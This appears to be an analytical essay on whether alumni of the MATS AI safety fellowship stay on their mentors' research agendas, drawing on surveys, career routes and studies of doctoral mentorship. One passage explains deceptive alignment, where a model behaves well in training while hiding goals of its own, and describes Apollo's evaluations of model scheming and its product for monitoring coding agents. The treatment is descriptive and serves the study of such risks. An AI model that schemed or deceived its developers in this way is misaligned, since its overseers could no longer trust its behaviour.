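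Pay gives alumni another reason to go where the vacancies are. On The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd estimated that a junior software engineer at a frontier company might earn around $350,000 a year, and said that these companies pay safety staff the same rates as other staff. He estimated that research scientists at FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, earned roughly $100,000 to $170,000, though he thought their salaries might have risen. Some nonprofits pay much more, and Kidd believed that METR offered over $300,000 for most roles.

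If these figures are about right, alumni have a financial reason to choose agendas that frontier companies pursue. Someone working on model organisms can take a better-paid job without changing agenda, while someone in agent foundations would probably have to switch. Because these companies pay safety and capabilities staff equally, alumni who work there have little financial reason to leave safety work.

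Other alumni take operations or capabilities jobs at these companies, where the employer decides what they work on. They have nearly always left their mentor's agenda, although a policy job could let a governance fellow continue their research.

The 2025 alumni survey doesn't show how many alumni take any of these jobs. Adding up the cohorts in the unsigned analysis gives 95% of 106 respondents at AI safety organizations and 81% at frontier companies, so at least three quarters must be in both groups. The analysis also doesn't separate safety staff from other employees.

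### Doctorates and second fellowships

Doctoral students generally have more freedom than employees, but they still need a supervisor who accepts their topic. Alumni who apply for a doctorate after the program can look for a supervisor with interests close to their mentor's, while those returning to one they had already started have a supervisor and often a half-finished thesis on something else.

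One respondent to the 2024 survey told MATS that the program had slightly harmed their relationship with their supervisor, because they had left for a while "to do stuff completely unrelated to my phd". A student like this has to drop the new subject or pursue it in their spare time unless the supervisor accepts it, which sometimes happens. Another respondent got more people at their university interested in alignment, and their adviser was about to offer a course on safety.

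If the Imperial College student's thesis project works out, the student could spend several years of the doctorate researching an idea from MATS, far longer than any extension would allow. The idea may still not be part of the mentor's agenda, since the student says they developed it themselves.

About 11% of the alumni in Clay's dataset took a second fellowship, which usually puts someone else in charge of the topic. In Astra's strategy and governance stream, for example, most fellows work on topics related to their mentor's, according to Constellation. An alumnus can look for a new mentor with the same agenda, but then loses some of the benefit of seeing how another group works.

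Cloud's career shows that a second fellowship doesn't have to end work on the first agenda. Anthropic lists his work on subliminal learning among its fellows' past projects, with Samuel Marks and Owain Evans among the mentors. Classifying him by that work alone would miss the later gradient routing paper and wrongly suggest that he had left Turner's agenda.

### Alumni who start organizations

Founders have the most freedom to choose an agenda. In its call for summer 2026, MATS said that around 10% of its alumni had co-founded AI safety startups, which would be about 45 of its 446 fellows. MATS has also said that most organizations start with one connector who has a new agenda, while everyone else iterates. If so, most founders will have left their mentor's agenda, though they may hire alumni who stay on it.

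Apollo Research, Timaeus and Simplex are among the best-known organizations that MATS alumni have founded. Apollo's founder, Marius Hobbhahn, was a fellow under Hubinger. MATS's *Marius Hobbhahn* mentions only his posts on mechanistic interpretability, but on his CV he describes the fellowship as research on deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model has goals of its own but behaves well during training because it has worked out that it is in training.

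Deceptive alignment was central to Hubinger's thinking. As Kidd summarized the argument on The Cognitive Revolution, training might produce a model with goals different from the ones it was trained for. If the model is clever enough, it will give its developers the answers they want whatever its goals are, so they can learn little about those goals from its good behavior.

Apollo works on much the same problem. According to Foresight Institute's *Marius Hobbhahn*, Apollo evaluates models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic before release and works with them to study scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers don't share. Apollo has therefore adapted Hubinger's agenda by keeping the concern about deceptive models and building a program of tests around it.

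Apollo now sells a product that monitors AI coding agents, which takes it further from his fellowship work. Its customers now have some influence on which problems it works on, as they would at any company.

Jesse Hoogland was a fellow in Hubinger's stream on deceptive AI, but Timaeus, which he founded, has a different agenda. It studies how models develop during training, using singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics that deals with models whose parameters are partly redundant. Its questions and mathematics came from outside Hubinger's stream, though the work could eventually help with deceptive AI by letting researchers see any hidden goals form.

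Simplex can't be classified this way because MATS lists it among the companies its alumni co-founded but doesn't say which founder was a fellow or who the mentor was. Kidd named two of its researchers, Adam Shai and Paul Riechers, as current MATS mentors in interpretability and called their work a long shot but very promising. An unusual agenda might mean the fellow left the mentor's agenda, but it could equally have started as the mentor's idea.

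Of the two organizations that can be classified, one adapts the mentor's agenda and the other departs from it. Founders sometimes continue the agenda instead, as Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean did when they started the AI Futures Project with their Astra mentor. These are prominent cases, so they don't show how often founders in general leave their mentor's agenda.

A program can be essential to a new organization even if the mentor didn't supply the organization's agenda. Hobbhahn says Apollo almost certainly wouldn't have happened without MATS. One reason he gives is that founders need to know and trust each other, and such people are hard to find. Spending a few months alongside dozens of other researchers can help someone find them, whatever the mentor works on.

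Some founders return as mentors. Kidd named Hobbhahn and Hoogland among the current mentors at MATS, along with the two Simplex researchers. Their fellows work on agendas that did not exist or were only starting when Hobbhahn and Hoogland were fellows.

### Comparison of the routes

| Route | Who chooses the next research question | Evidence | Does it favor staying on the mentor's agenda? |
|---|---|---|---|
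| Mentor's own team | Mentor | Individual cases such as Bhatt, but no published count | Yes, as long as the mentor keeps the agenda |
| Another safety organization | Employer | MATS's interviews with employers; 21 alumni who credited a mentor's reference | Only if the employer works on it; staying in the area is more likely |
| Safety research at a frontier company | Team lead, within company priorities | Over 35% of Anthropic's fellows joined the company; no breakdown by team | Unclear |
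| Other work at a frontier company | Employer | Clay's estimate that 4.5% of alumni work outside the safety teams | No |
| Doctorate | Student and supervisor | A few survey answers | Yes, if the supervisor accepts the topic |
| Second fellowship | New mentor, often together with the fellow | About 11% of alumni in Clay's dataset; Cloud's career | Usually not, though the first agenda can continue alongside |
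| New organization | Founders, with some influence from funders and customers | Apollo adapts, Timaeus departs, the AI Futures Project continues; Simplex unknown | Usually not, unless the mentor is a co-founder |

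## What studies of doctoral supervisors and their students add

In several fields outside alignment, researchers who study science have compared the papers of doctoral students and postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after a doctorate) with those of their mentors. Most studied whether leaving a mentor's topics helps a career rather than how many people leave, but their work still shows how to measure whether someone has left and whether it is a problem if few people stay.

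### How scientists move away from their mentors

Xing, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The independence paradox in scientific careers*, came closest to measuring whether students stay on their mentor's agenda. They matched about 500,000 mentor-student pairs in chemistry, neuroscience and physics to nearly 10 million papers from 1960 to 2021, then sorted each pair's papers into topics. A topic is primary if the mentor published more on it than on their median topic, secondary if the mentor published on it less than that, and new if only the student published on it. *R*, the share of a student's topics that are new, runs from 0 for a student who worked only on the mentor's topics to 1 for a student who worked on none of them.

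In all three fields, students with an *R* of 1 were the smallest group. The most-cited fifth of students mostly combined the mentor's topics with new ones, and they were less likely than students in general to work only on the mentor's topics.

*R* covers a scientist's whole career, including papers written with the mentor during training, so this result doesn't mean that most scientists stay on their mentor's topics. Someone who worked on one of the mentor's topics as a student and on three new ones over the next 30 years has an *R* of 0.75, but counts as having left under the definition used for alignment alumni.

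In their first ten years, students received about as many citations for work on the mentor's primary topics as for work on the secondary ones. Secondary topics brought in far more citations than primary ones between years 10 and 20, and new topics surpassed the primary ones only after year 20. Citations lag behind research, so the students probably changed topics earlier than the citation counts suggest, but the change seems to have been gradual.

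Everyone in the dataset had published at least 20 papers, and the comparison with the most-cited fifth covers only people who first published before 1990. The results are therefore comparable to persistence among alumni who are still in research. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that the results can't show what happened to students who tried to become independent early and then left science.

### Measuring the distance between two researchers

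Xing and colleagues also calculated how far apart each mentor and student were. They drew a network of the pair's papers and linked any two that some later paper cites together, on the assumption that such papers are usually about related subjects. For each combination of a student's paper and a mentor's paper, they counted the links on the shortest route between them. The distance between the two people is the average:

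*L* = sum of the shortest routes ÷ (student's papers × mentor's papers)

Suppose a mentor has written papers M1 and M2, a student has written S1 and S2, and the links form a chain: M1–M2–S1–S2.

| | M1 | M2 |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | 2 links | 1 link |
| S2 | 3 links | 2 links |

The distance is (2 + 1 + 3 + 2) ÷ 4 = 2.

If no later paper cites S2 together with any of the others, no route leads to it, so Xing and colleagues substitute the longest of the shortest routes elsewhere in the network, which here is the two links between S1 and M1. The distance becomes (2 + 1 + 2 + 2) ÷ 4 = 1.75, and the student appears slightly closer to the mentor after writing a paper that nobody connects with the mentor's work. This is unlikely to matter much for scientists with hundreds of papers, but it could matter a lot for alignment alumni, who often have only a few papers, most of them too recent to have many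 citations.

To check their result in a way that avoids this problem, Xing and colleagues also compared the text of papers. They converted titles and abstracts to lists of numbers and measured their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common, then subtracted it from 1 to get a distance. The students with the most citations over their careers were at a moderate distance from their mentors by both methods, while those who stayed very close or went very far had fewer citations.

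Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018) also used abstracts in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, but left out papers that the mentor and trainee had written together. Under the same rule, some alignment alumni would have no papers left to compare.

### Whether leaving the mentor's topics pays

In *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020) studied 37,157 mentors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. Because good mentors attract good students, the researchers matched mentors who would later win a scientific prize with mentors who wouldn't, using 11 characteristics such as citations, number of students and university rank. Students of both groups got first jobs at similarly ranked universities, but the future prizewinners' students had about 2.1 times the odds of winning a prize themselves.

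Students also won more prizes if their topics differed more from their mentor's and if they wrote a smaller share of their papers with the mentor. In the regression table, a ten-percentage-point increase in the share of joint papers is associated with about 24% lower odds of a prize. The effect given in the text is weaker, equivalent to about 14% lower odds.

These results are less secure than the one about prizewinning mentors, because Ma and colleagues matched mentors but didn't pair each student who left the mentor's topics with a similar student who stayed. The share of a student's papers written with the mentor also depends on how long the student's career lasts. Suppose two students each write 10 papers with their mentor, and one leaves science after 12 papers while the other publishes 200 in total. Joint papers make up 83% of the first student's work and 5% of the second's, and the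 second student is far more likely to win a prize whether or not independence helps. Ma and colleagues control for students' citations and number of co-authors, which probably removes only part of this effect.

Doing work similar to a mentor's seems to help trainees stay in academic research. Liénard and colleagues followed 18,856 life scientists who each had a doctoral and a postdoctoral mentor. The study counted scientists as having stayed if they later trained at least one student or postdoc of their own, which 60% never did. Those who stayed had written papers more similar to the work of both mentors. They also tended to have chosen two mentors who differed from each other. Liénard and colleagues think the most successful trainees combine ideas from two separate subfields, which requires staying reasonably close to each.

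*Advisor–Advisee Research Overlap and Its Implications for Scientists’ Early-Career Performance*, by Waverly Ding and three co-authors, also linked closeness to better results. They studied 11,289 biomedical scientists trained in the United States between 1985 and 2009. According to HKU Business School's summary of the paper, those whose research overlapped more with their advisor's won more major federal grants in their first ten years as independent researchers. They also published more and were cited more. The likely reason is tacit knowledge, skills people learn by working together and can't easily write down. All the scientists had already become faculty, though, so the study can't show whether overlap helps people get that far.

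### Moving away from one's own past work

In 2025, Hill and others measured how far scientists move from their own earlier work by comparing the journals a paper cites with those its author had cited over the previous three years. A paper that cites the same mix of journals scores 0, and one that cites entirely new journals scores 1. They described a "pivot penalty", in which a paper tends to have less impact the higher its score.

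In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a reviewer praised the data but questioned measuring pivots by journals instead of fields and thought the benefits of pivoting needed more attention. Journals would be an even cruder measure in alignment. Papers on steering vectors and papers on AI control probably cite many of the same machine learning conferences, so an alumnus could change agendas and still have a pivot score close to 0.

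*Become a better you* (2021) suggests the opposite. Scientists who changed direction more between their early and late papers saw a larger rise in citations per paper. But someone whose early work attracted little attention has more reason to change topics and more room to improve. A rise from one citation per paper to three counts as a 200% gain, while one from 30 to 40 counts as 33%.

| Study | Distance from | Outcome | Who did better |
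|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Mentor's topics | Scientific prizes | Those further away |
| Xing and colleagues | Mentor's papers | Citations over a career | Those at a moderate distance |
| Liénard and colleagues | Each mentor's papers | Training students of one's own | Those closer |
| Ding and co-authors | Advisor's research | Early grants, papers and citations | Those closer |
| Hill and others | Own previous three years | Impact of a single paper | Those closer |
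| *Become a better you* | Own early papers | Rise in citations per paper | Those further away |

### How these findings fit together

Independence from a mentor can be associated with success even if sudden changes of topic are harmful, because a researcher can leave the mentor's topics gradually. If research topics were places along a road, a mentor might stay at kilometer 0 while a former student moved one kilometer a year. After ten years she would be ten kilometers from her mentor, but she would never have been more than three kilometers from anything she had published in the previous three years. Ma and colleagues would count her as independent, and Hill and colleagues would find no large pivot in her record.

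Career changers can do the opposite. If a neuroscientist joins an interpretability stream and adopts the mentor's agenda, his new work is very close to the mentor's but far from everything he has published, so staying on that agenda is a pivot for him.

The studies also measure different outcomes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that of 1,000 students who stay on their mentor's topics, ten win a prize and 300 leave science, while of 1,000 who move away, 20 win a prize and 400 leave. Moving away would look better in a study of prizes but worse in a study of who remains in science. Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020), in *A genealogical approach to academic success*, found a similar pattern among more than 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related parts of physics and chemistry. Having supervisors with different expertise made a student more likely to train many students later, but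 also more likely to train none.

*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports that people who applied for a doctorate in a new discipline were less likely to get in and, once enrolled, less likely to graduate. They were also no more likely to produce exceptional work. Changing discipline before a doctorate is a much bigger step than moving from one alignment agenda to another, so the disadvantages for alumni who switch are probably smaller.

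These findings don't show that a high persistence rate is a sign of a good program. If the pattern in these fields holds for alignment, the strongest alumni will often keep part of their mentor's agenda and add their own questions, so a strict count would record many of them as having left.

### What it costs to change direction

Established scientists are reluctant to change topics even for large sums. The US National Institutes of Health sometimes invites applications on a particular subject, and Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these calls to estimate how much money it takes to change a scientist's direction. According to the American Council on Science and Health, he measured how close a call was to a scientist's work by how much of the call's vocabulary appeared in the scientist's earlier abstracts. According to the American Economic Association's summary, scientists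 were much more likely to apply when a call was close to their work.

In LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), Myers estimated that researchers would have to expect roughly $4 million to change 30% of their science, more than NIH awards under any of its common grants. In the abstract of his working paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), he put the price of a change of one standard deviation at an extra $1 million a year. Both estimates predate the published article, whose abstract describes the amount only as substantial, so they are best read as orders of magnitude.

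Persuading a new alumnus to change subject should take far less money. NIH applicants typically have laboratories, staff and a reputation in their subject, all of which lose value if they change it, whereas a new alumnus has a laptop and perhaps one paper. Six months of the MATS extension stipend comes to about $46,000, roughly 1% of Myers's $4 million, and many fellows would presumably take up a somewhat different project for that amount. Myers's figures are therefore little guide to how firmly alumni hold to their mentor's agenda soon after a program, though they may apply to those who go on to spend ten years building a team around it.

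### From doctorates to short programs

The studies of mentors don't cover computer science, the academic field closest to most alignment research. Doctorates also differ from programs like MATS in several ways that should affect whether people stay on their mentor's agenda.

The most obvious difference is length. A doctorate usually takes four to six years, while a MATS fellow who gets a six-month extension spends about 38 weeks in the program, around a seventh of a five-year doctorate. This should lower persistence, especially when measured by agenda, because the fellow has fewer papers to build on and fewer specialized skills to lose by switching. If tacit knowledge is the main benefit of staying close to an advisor, as Ding and her co-authors think, a fellow who met their mentor for an hour a week has gained less of it and has less reason to stay.

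Many fellows also arrive with their own expertise, which lowers persistence if it lies outside the mentor's area. For example, a physicist who spends nine months on interpretability will still have mostly physics papers from the past three years, so by the measure Hill and others use, returning to physics is a smaller pivot than staying in alignment. For a fellow who worked on interpretability before the program, staying is the smaller pivot, so earlier expertise raises persistence.

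Two other findings suggest that fellows who already have a doctorate may be more open to a new mentor's influence than this implies. Liénard and colleagues found that postdoctoral mentors mattered more than doctoral ones for whether trainees stayed in research, and these fellows meet their program mentor after their doctoral supervisor, as they would a postdoctoral mentor. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* reports that a letter from someone who publishes in the new discipline appeared to remove about three quarters of the disadvantage that people changing disciplines face in admissions. A program mentor can write such a letter for a newcomer. Like a job reference, it should do more to keep the newcomer in the mentor's research area than on the mentor's agenda.

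Alignment is also a young field whose agendas can change within a year or two, as Nanda's and Turner's did. This should lower persistence by agenda, because an alumnus who keeps up with the field will move away from what the stream worked on during the fellowship. It has less effect on persistence by area and could raise it, since a small field has few areas to move to. Xing and colleagues observed a slow shift in which new topics overtook the mentor's primary ones after 20 years, but programs like MATS are too recent for anyone to look for this among their alumni.

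Jobs outside universities could make it more or less likely that alumni stay on their mentor's agenda, but overall they probably make it less likely. A young professor who continues a supervisor's research risks looking unoriginal and may compete with the supervisor for grants. In chemistry and neuroscience, Xing and colleagues found that students who kept writing many papers with their mentor after the first five years ended up with fewer citations. Companies and nonprofits have less reason to penalize continuing a mentor's research, since their researchers often work on one agenda together, so alumni who join their mentor's team can stay on its agenda for years. But mentors can hire only some of their fellows, and other employers usually choose the agenda, whereas a professor can choose to keep an old one.

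## What a persistence rate says about the mentor's influence

An alumnus can spend ten years on a mentor's agenda without the mentor having changed anything, because he might have worked on it anyway. A mentor's influence is the difference between two probabilities for the same kind of person:

influence = chance of working on the agenda later, with this mentor − chance of working on it later, without this mentor

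The formula works for research areas too. Nobody can observe both outcomes for one person, so measuring influence requires a comparison group.

Suppose 100 people finish interpretability streams, and three years later 60 of them work in interpretability. The program narrowly rejected another 100 similar applicants to the same streams, and 45 of those work in interpretability too. The mentors' influence is then 60 − 45 = 15 percentage points, a quarter of the observed persistence. (These counts are invented.)

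Correcting only for chance would overstate the mentors' influence. By the earlier estimate, about 25% of an interpretability mentor's alumni would end up in interpretability by chance, which leaves 35 percentage points to explain. The mentors account for 15 of those points, and the other 20 come from traits that applicants to interpretability streams share, mainly an interest in interpretability.

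The 15-point difference is a net effect. Mentors might have drawn 20 people into the area and put off five who would otherwise have stayed. The estimate is also imprecise. With 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 29 points. The calculation would be useless for a single mentor with four fellows.

The mentor's influence also depends on what the fellow would have done without this mentor. If the alternative is another interpretability mentor, the influence on the fellow's research area is probably close to zero, even if the choice of mentor decides the agenda. If the alternative is a software job, the influence could be large. Rejected applicants are a mixed comparison group, because some join other programs and others go back to their jobs.

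### Other reasons for a high rate

Many of a mentor's alumni may stay in the mentor's area simply because the mentor chose people who already wanted to work in it. MATS selects mentors first, then fellows to each mentor's specifications. For winter 2023–24, Neel Nanda asked applicants to spend about ten hours trying to make progress on an open problem in mechanistic interpretability. David Dalrymple asked applicants for their favorite formal definition of a stochastic hybrid system, a mathematical model that combines gradual change, sudden jumps and randomness. Few people would complete either application without some interest in the subject.

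Mentors also select for ability. In the same cohort, 40% of the people MATS accepted had perfect scores on a general programming test, compared with 15% of applicants. Selecting for programming ability shouldn't do much to keep alumni in one research area, since good programmers can work in most of them.

Alumni can also stay on a project because they have funding for it. In winter 2023–24, 42 fellows asked the Long-Term Future Fund to pay for an extension, and 30 received grants. Many reused parts of the research plan they had written for MATS, so the grant paid for work they were already doing with their mentor. Staying on the project was partly due to the mentor's influence, since the mentor's endorsement mattered for admission to the extension, but endorsing a fellow is different from convincing them that an agenda is worth pursuing.

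If most vacancies are in interpretability, alumni and rejected applicants will both tend to end up there, so comparing the two groups removes this effect. The comparison also removes the effect of an area growing everywhere. Suppose persistence among evaluations alumni rises from 40% in one cohort to 55% in a later one, while the share of rejected applicants working in evaluations rises from 25% to 40%. The difference due to the mentors is 15 points in both cohorts, but someone looking only at alumni would think the mentors' influence had grown.

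Selection and growth explain much less of the persistence rate when only a few people work on an agenda. If 20% of alumni still work on such an agenda, and 2% of rejected applicants now do too, the mentor's influence accounts for 18 of the 20 percentage points. Some of the rejected applicants may have wanted to work on it but had no opportunity, so the mentor may have provided access more than persuasion.

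It can also be unclear who influenced whom. One MATS mentor, when asked about the biggest difference mentoring had made, named "the whole line of steering vectors" from an earlier cohort. As with Cloud and gradient routing, fellows who helped create an agenda can stay on it without having adopted the mentor's interests.

### How a low rate can hide influence

Thomas Larsen now works on forecasting and has left the agendas of both his MATS mentors. In a statement reproduced by Longterm Wiki, he says that without MATS he would have been teaching himself infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of reasoning when none of one's hypotheses is exactly right. He liked math and had no view of his own about which parts of alignment mattered. After the program, he felt able to focus on the most important parts of the problem.

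If Larsen is right, the program changed the course of his research, and his mentors probably contributed to that change. The persistence rate doesn't reflect their influence because he left their agendas. The formula for influence doesn't reflect it either, because it measures only how strongly mentors draw people toward their own agendas, and Larsen presumably wouldn't be on his mentors' agendas if he had never worked with them.

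Alumni can also take a mentor's methods and standards to other agendas. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, one respondent said the most valuable part of the program was "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers". Suppose an interpretability mentor insists that fellows compare every new technique with the simplest alternative. An alumna who keeps doing this in evaluations has left both the mentor's agenda and interpretability, but her work is better because of the mentor. To detect this influence, readers would have to look for the habit in alumni's papers and check whether it is less common in papers by rejected applicants.

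Good mentoring may even lower persistence. MATS wants fellows to develop research taste, which it defines as including the ability to judge when to stop or change a line of research. A fellow who learns this may decide to leave the mentor's agenda. Fellows in winter 2023–24 also rated their knowledge of other organizations' agendas almost two points higher on a ten-point scale at the end of the program than at the start, a larger gain than they reported in technical skill or taste. This knowledge gives them more agendas to move to.

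If 30% of a mentor's alumni stay in the area, compared with 45% of similar applicants, the mentor's influence is −15 percentage points. On balance, that mentor has changed as many careers as one with an influence of +15. A negative influence needn't be a failure. Jay Bailey, who took part in Nanda's remote training in winter 2022–23 but didn't get into the in-person program, said the training helped him understand whether he wanted to pursue mechanistic interpretability in the long term. Finding out after a month instead of three years that the answer is no would also be useful.

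### What fellows say about their mentors

Fellows value their mentors highly, but many value their peers just as much. *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem* (Drew, Gil et al., 2023) reports that 61% of fellows credited their mentor with at least half the program's value. In the following cohort, 38% called mentorship the most valuable part of the program, and about 31% chose their peers. In the 2024 alumni survey, 72% rated mentorship as the most valuable part or a significant portion of the value, while 82% said the same of their peers.

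The results are compatible because the questions differ. Someone who thinks their mentor and their peers each supplied a third of the value would probably count toward both the 72% and the 82%, but not the 61%.

Fellows also spend far more time with each other than with their mentors. The median fellow in winter 2023–24 reported communicating with their mentor for two hours a week, or about 20 hours over the ten-week research phase. Peers' effect on persistence depends on which peers a fellow spends time with. In 2023, MATS generally put the members of a stream in the same office, where they could reinforce each other's interest in the stream's agenda, but it tried to split streams up for housing and discussion groups, which exposed fellows to other agendas.

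None of these ratings measures how much a mentor influenced a fellow's choice of agenda. A mentor can provide most of a program's value by reading drafts and catching mistakes, even for a fellow who already knew what to work on. *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem* suggests that fellows with earlier connections to the field got relatively more of their value from their mentor, and less from peers and the local research community. Those fellows are more likely to have arrived with settled interests. So the fellows who credit their mentors most could be among those whose agendas changed least.

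Some written comments do concern research direction. One fellow in winter 2023–24 praised their mentor's advice on which directions to prefer and thought they would have done much less valuable work alone. Another said their mentor knew the project only at a high level, which they thought was "great for intellectual freedom and exploration". Both seem to have appreciated their mentors, but only the first describes the mentor changing what they worked on.

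### What fellows would have done otherwise

MATS also asked fellows what they would have done that season without the program.

| Alternative to MATS | Summer 2023 | Winter 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Research without a mentor | 50% | 24% |
| Research with a mentor | 13 people | 13% (8 people) |
| Work at a tech company | 41% | 21% |
| Learning skills independently | 46% | Not reported |
| Taking classes | Not reported | 13% |

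The two columns aren't directly comparable because fellows could choose several answers in summer 2023, while in winter they were asked for the category that best described their situation. This change alone could explain the apparent halving of independent research.

The answers suggest that MATS brought a fair number of people into alignment research sooner than they would have entered it on their own. They are weaker evidence of its effect on which agendas fellows worked on. A fellow who would otherwise have been at a software company was unlikely to be working on the mentor's agenda that winter, but might have applied again the next year. Half the fellows in summer 2023 might have done independent research, but nobody asked them what they would have worked on. One fellow in the winter cohort expected to be "doing similar research but more independently and with less mentorship".

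The question was also about what fellows would have done without MATS, which is different from what they would have done without their mentor. One fellow in summer 2023 would have done a remote internship with the same mentor, so we can't learn anything about the mentor's influence from that fellow's answer.

Even with a better question, self-reports would be weak evidence about agenda choice. People can't observe the career they would otherwise have had, and they tend to find good reasons for the one they have. Grateful fellows may give a mentor too much credit, while fellows encouraged to take ownership of a project may come to remember the mentor's idea as their own. One alumnus in the 2024 survey said the main benefit was a better picture of the field, acquired by "an osmosis process" that was hard to attribute to specific people. If influence works like that, fellows won't reliably know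 where their interests came from.

### Whether programs shape interests or select for them

The clearest disagreement about this is in the comments on MATS's retrospective of its winter 2023–24 program. The disagreement began with a survey in which 23 fellows said which organizations they wanted at a career fair. The top three were Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A commenter who works in AI policy doubted that these were the most useful places for most fellows to go and asked whether MATS's culture was responsible.

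Ryan Kidd answered that most fellows worked on agendas with leading teams at those companies. By his count, 44% worked on interpretability and 17% on oversight or control. Fellows seemed to like the idea of working at a government institute or an evaluations organization but preferred to continue their current agenda. He added that this preference "might be overdetermined", given how strongly MATS had selected them to work on that agenda. That is, the selection alone might explain the preference, whatever happened during the program.

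The commenter replied that the cohort's interests were "a function of the program and its selection process". MATS chooses both the mentors and the fellows, so it could have selected more people interested in governance. The commenter pointed out that ERA was giving two thirds of its places to governance and technical governance.

Nanda defended the fellows' preferences, noting that the argument assumes fellows want to stay in the field they worked on at MATS, which in his experience is "often but not always true". This is the only direct statement about persistence in the exchange. It comes from a mentor with many alumni, but it doesn't separate selection from influence either.

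Kidd and the commenter disagree less than they seem to, because a program can determine what its cohort works on without changing anyone's mind. If MATS replaced ten interpretability mentors with ten governance mentors, it would admit different people, and the cohort's interests would shift even if every fellow left with the interests they brought. The commenter is right about the cohort as a whole, but Kidd could still be right that individual fellows stay on an agenda because they already liked it.

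The makeup of the cohorts supports the commenter. Mechanistic interpretability made up about a fifth of final projects in summer 2023 and featured in 37% of talks the following winter. Evaluations and demonstrations of model capabilities made up a third of projects in summer, but 18% of fellows worked on them in winter. The measures differ slightly, but the changes are large for half a year, and 16 of the winter's 23 mentors were new. MATS worries about unintentionally steering the field by supporting too many mentors with one style of research, since it had about 60 fellows when the field had about 500 technical researchers.

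Kidd replied that MATS couldn't change the mix at will. For summer 2023, it approached seven governance and strategy researchers, and only one was interested in mentoring. It later approached 25, and four governance mentors had signed up for summer 2024. The shortage of willing mentors limited MATS's options, but it also implies that the supply of mentors affects which interests a cohort has.

A year earlier, *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (Kidd, 2023) responded to critics who feared that training programs would fill the field with people who defer too much to others. According to the post, MATS encourages fellows to own their projects and tells them to "download but don't defer" when they learn how their mentors think. Fellows must write down the threat their research addresses and why the project would help. Several had switched mentors when their interests diverged.

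The survey from that summer only partly fits this. About a quarter of fellows said they had total creative control over their research direction, another quarter picked a project from a list or worked on one their mentor had assigned, and the remaining half were somewhere in between. These answers show that many mentors strongly influenced the choice of topic, and fellows can keep working on a topic their mentor chose long after the program ends. They don't show that anyone deferred to a mentor, because a fellow can think critically about an assigned project.

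The switches show that some fellows put their own interests ahead of their first mentor's agenda. Switching also creates a second round of selection. A fellow who moves from a control stream to an interpretability stream because of an existing interest, and stays in interpretability afterward, looks like a success for the second mentor. Counting such fellows under their first mentor avoids crediting the second mentor for that interest, but it understates the influence of the first mentor, whom they barely worked with.

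Kidd also argued that most fellows would have worked in AI or machine learning without MATS, because the median fellow was a graduate student in a technical subject and only 10% were undergraduates. This is plausible, but AI and machine learning are much broader than a single research area. Someone certain to work in machine learning could still have gone into interpretability, control or advertising. For fellows open to several areas, the mentor who happened to accept them may have made a large difference to which one they entered. MATS let people apply to more than one mentor, and some did.

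The evidence therefore favors selection as the main explanation of what a cohort works on. The surveys can't show how much mentors change individual fellows, but programs have other data that could.

### Comparing fellows by their interests at application

Programs already have applications in which people describe what they want to work on. Readers could sort these applications by area before looking at anyone's later career, then compare fellows and rejected applicants who started with the same interests. In the example at the start of this section, suppose 80 of the 100 fellows were already interested in interpretability when they applied, but only 60 of the 100 rejected applicants were.

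| Interest at application | Fellows later in interpretability | Rejected applicants later in interpretability | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 56 of 80 (70%) | 39 of 60 (65%) | 5 points |
| Something else | 4 of 20 (20%) | 6 of 40 (15%) | 5 points |
| Everyone | 60 of 100 (60%) | 45 of 100 (45%) | 15 points |

Among people with the same starting interests, mentors made a difference of only five points. The other ten points arose because the program admitted more people who were already interested.

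The main problem is that applicants write what they think a mentor wants to read. Someone with no settled interests will sound devoted to interpretability in an application to Nanda. Applicants' papers, posts and code from the year before would be more reliable evidence, though many have none. After admitting fellows, a program could also ask what they would work on if they had a year's salary and no instructions. They would have less reason to flatter the mentor by then, and the program could ask again when the fellowship ends. Rejected applicants would have to answer the same question for the comparison to work.

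### Following applicants who narrowly missed a place

Rejected applicants near a mentor's cutoff are the most natural comparison group, and there are many of them. MATS had 429 applicants and 63 fellows in winter 2023–24, and now has many more applicants. A researcher would need each mentor's scores or rankings and a way to find out what the rejected applicants did later. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 15 percentage points, the study would need about 170 people in each group, so it would have to combine several mentors and probably several cohorts.

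The participants in Nanda's training phase are an unusually well-documented group. He accepted 30 people for winter 2023–24, had them do a research sprint in pairs, and took ten into the main program, based mostly on that work. The other 20 were interested enough to complete a demanding month of training, and he knows how well each of them did.

But Nanda had also taught them for a month. Itamar Pres, who trained with him in summer 2023, finished eager to do more and followed the field closely afterward. If training alone keeps people in interpretability, comparing the ten with the 20 will underestimate Nanda's total influence, because it would measure only what the main program adds.

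Other programs cause a similar problem. A rejected applicant may join Astra or SPAR under a mentor in the same area, or get into MATS on their next attempt. One fellow in the winter cohort named Astra as the alternative to MATS. If many rejected applicants find another interpretability mentor, the two groups will look alike even if mentors have a strong influence. Excluding these people would create a different bias, because keener applicants are more likely to try again. It would be better to keep them and describe the result as the effect of getting a place with this mentor at this time.

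People who left the field are also harder to trace, especially if they never got into a program. If researchers find 90% of alumni but only 60% of rejected applicants, and most of the people they miss have left the field, the rejected applicants will look more persistent than they are, and the mentors will look less influential.

### When a mentor withdraws

Sometimes a mentor selects fellows and then can't take them. These fellows passed the same selection as those whom a mentor did supervise, so they would be a better comparison group than rejected applicants. A researcher would need to know whom the mentor had chosen, when and why the mentor withdrew, and what the program offered the fellows instead.

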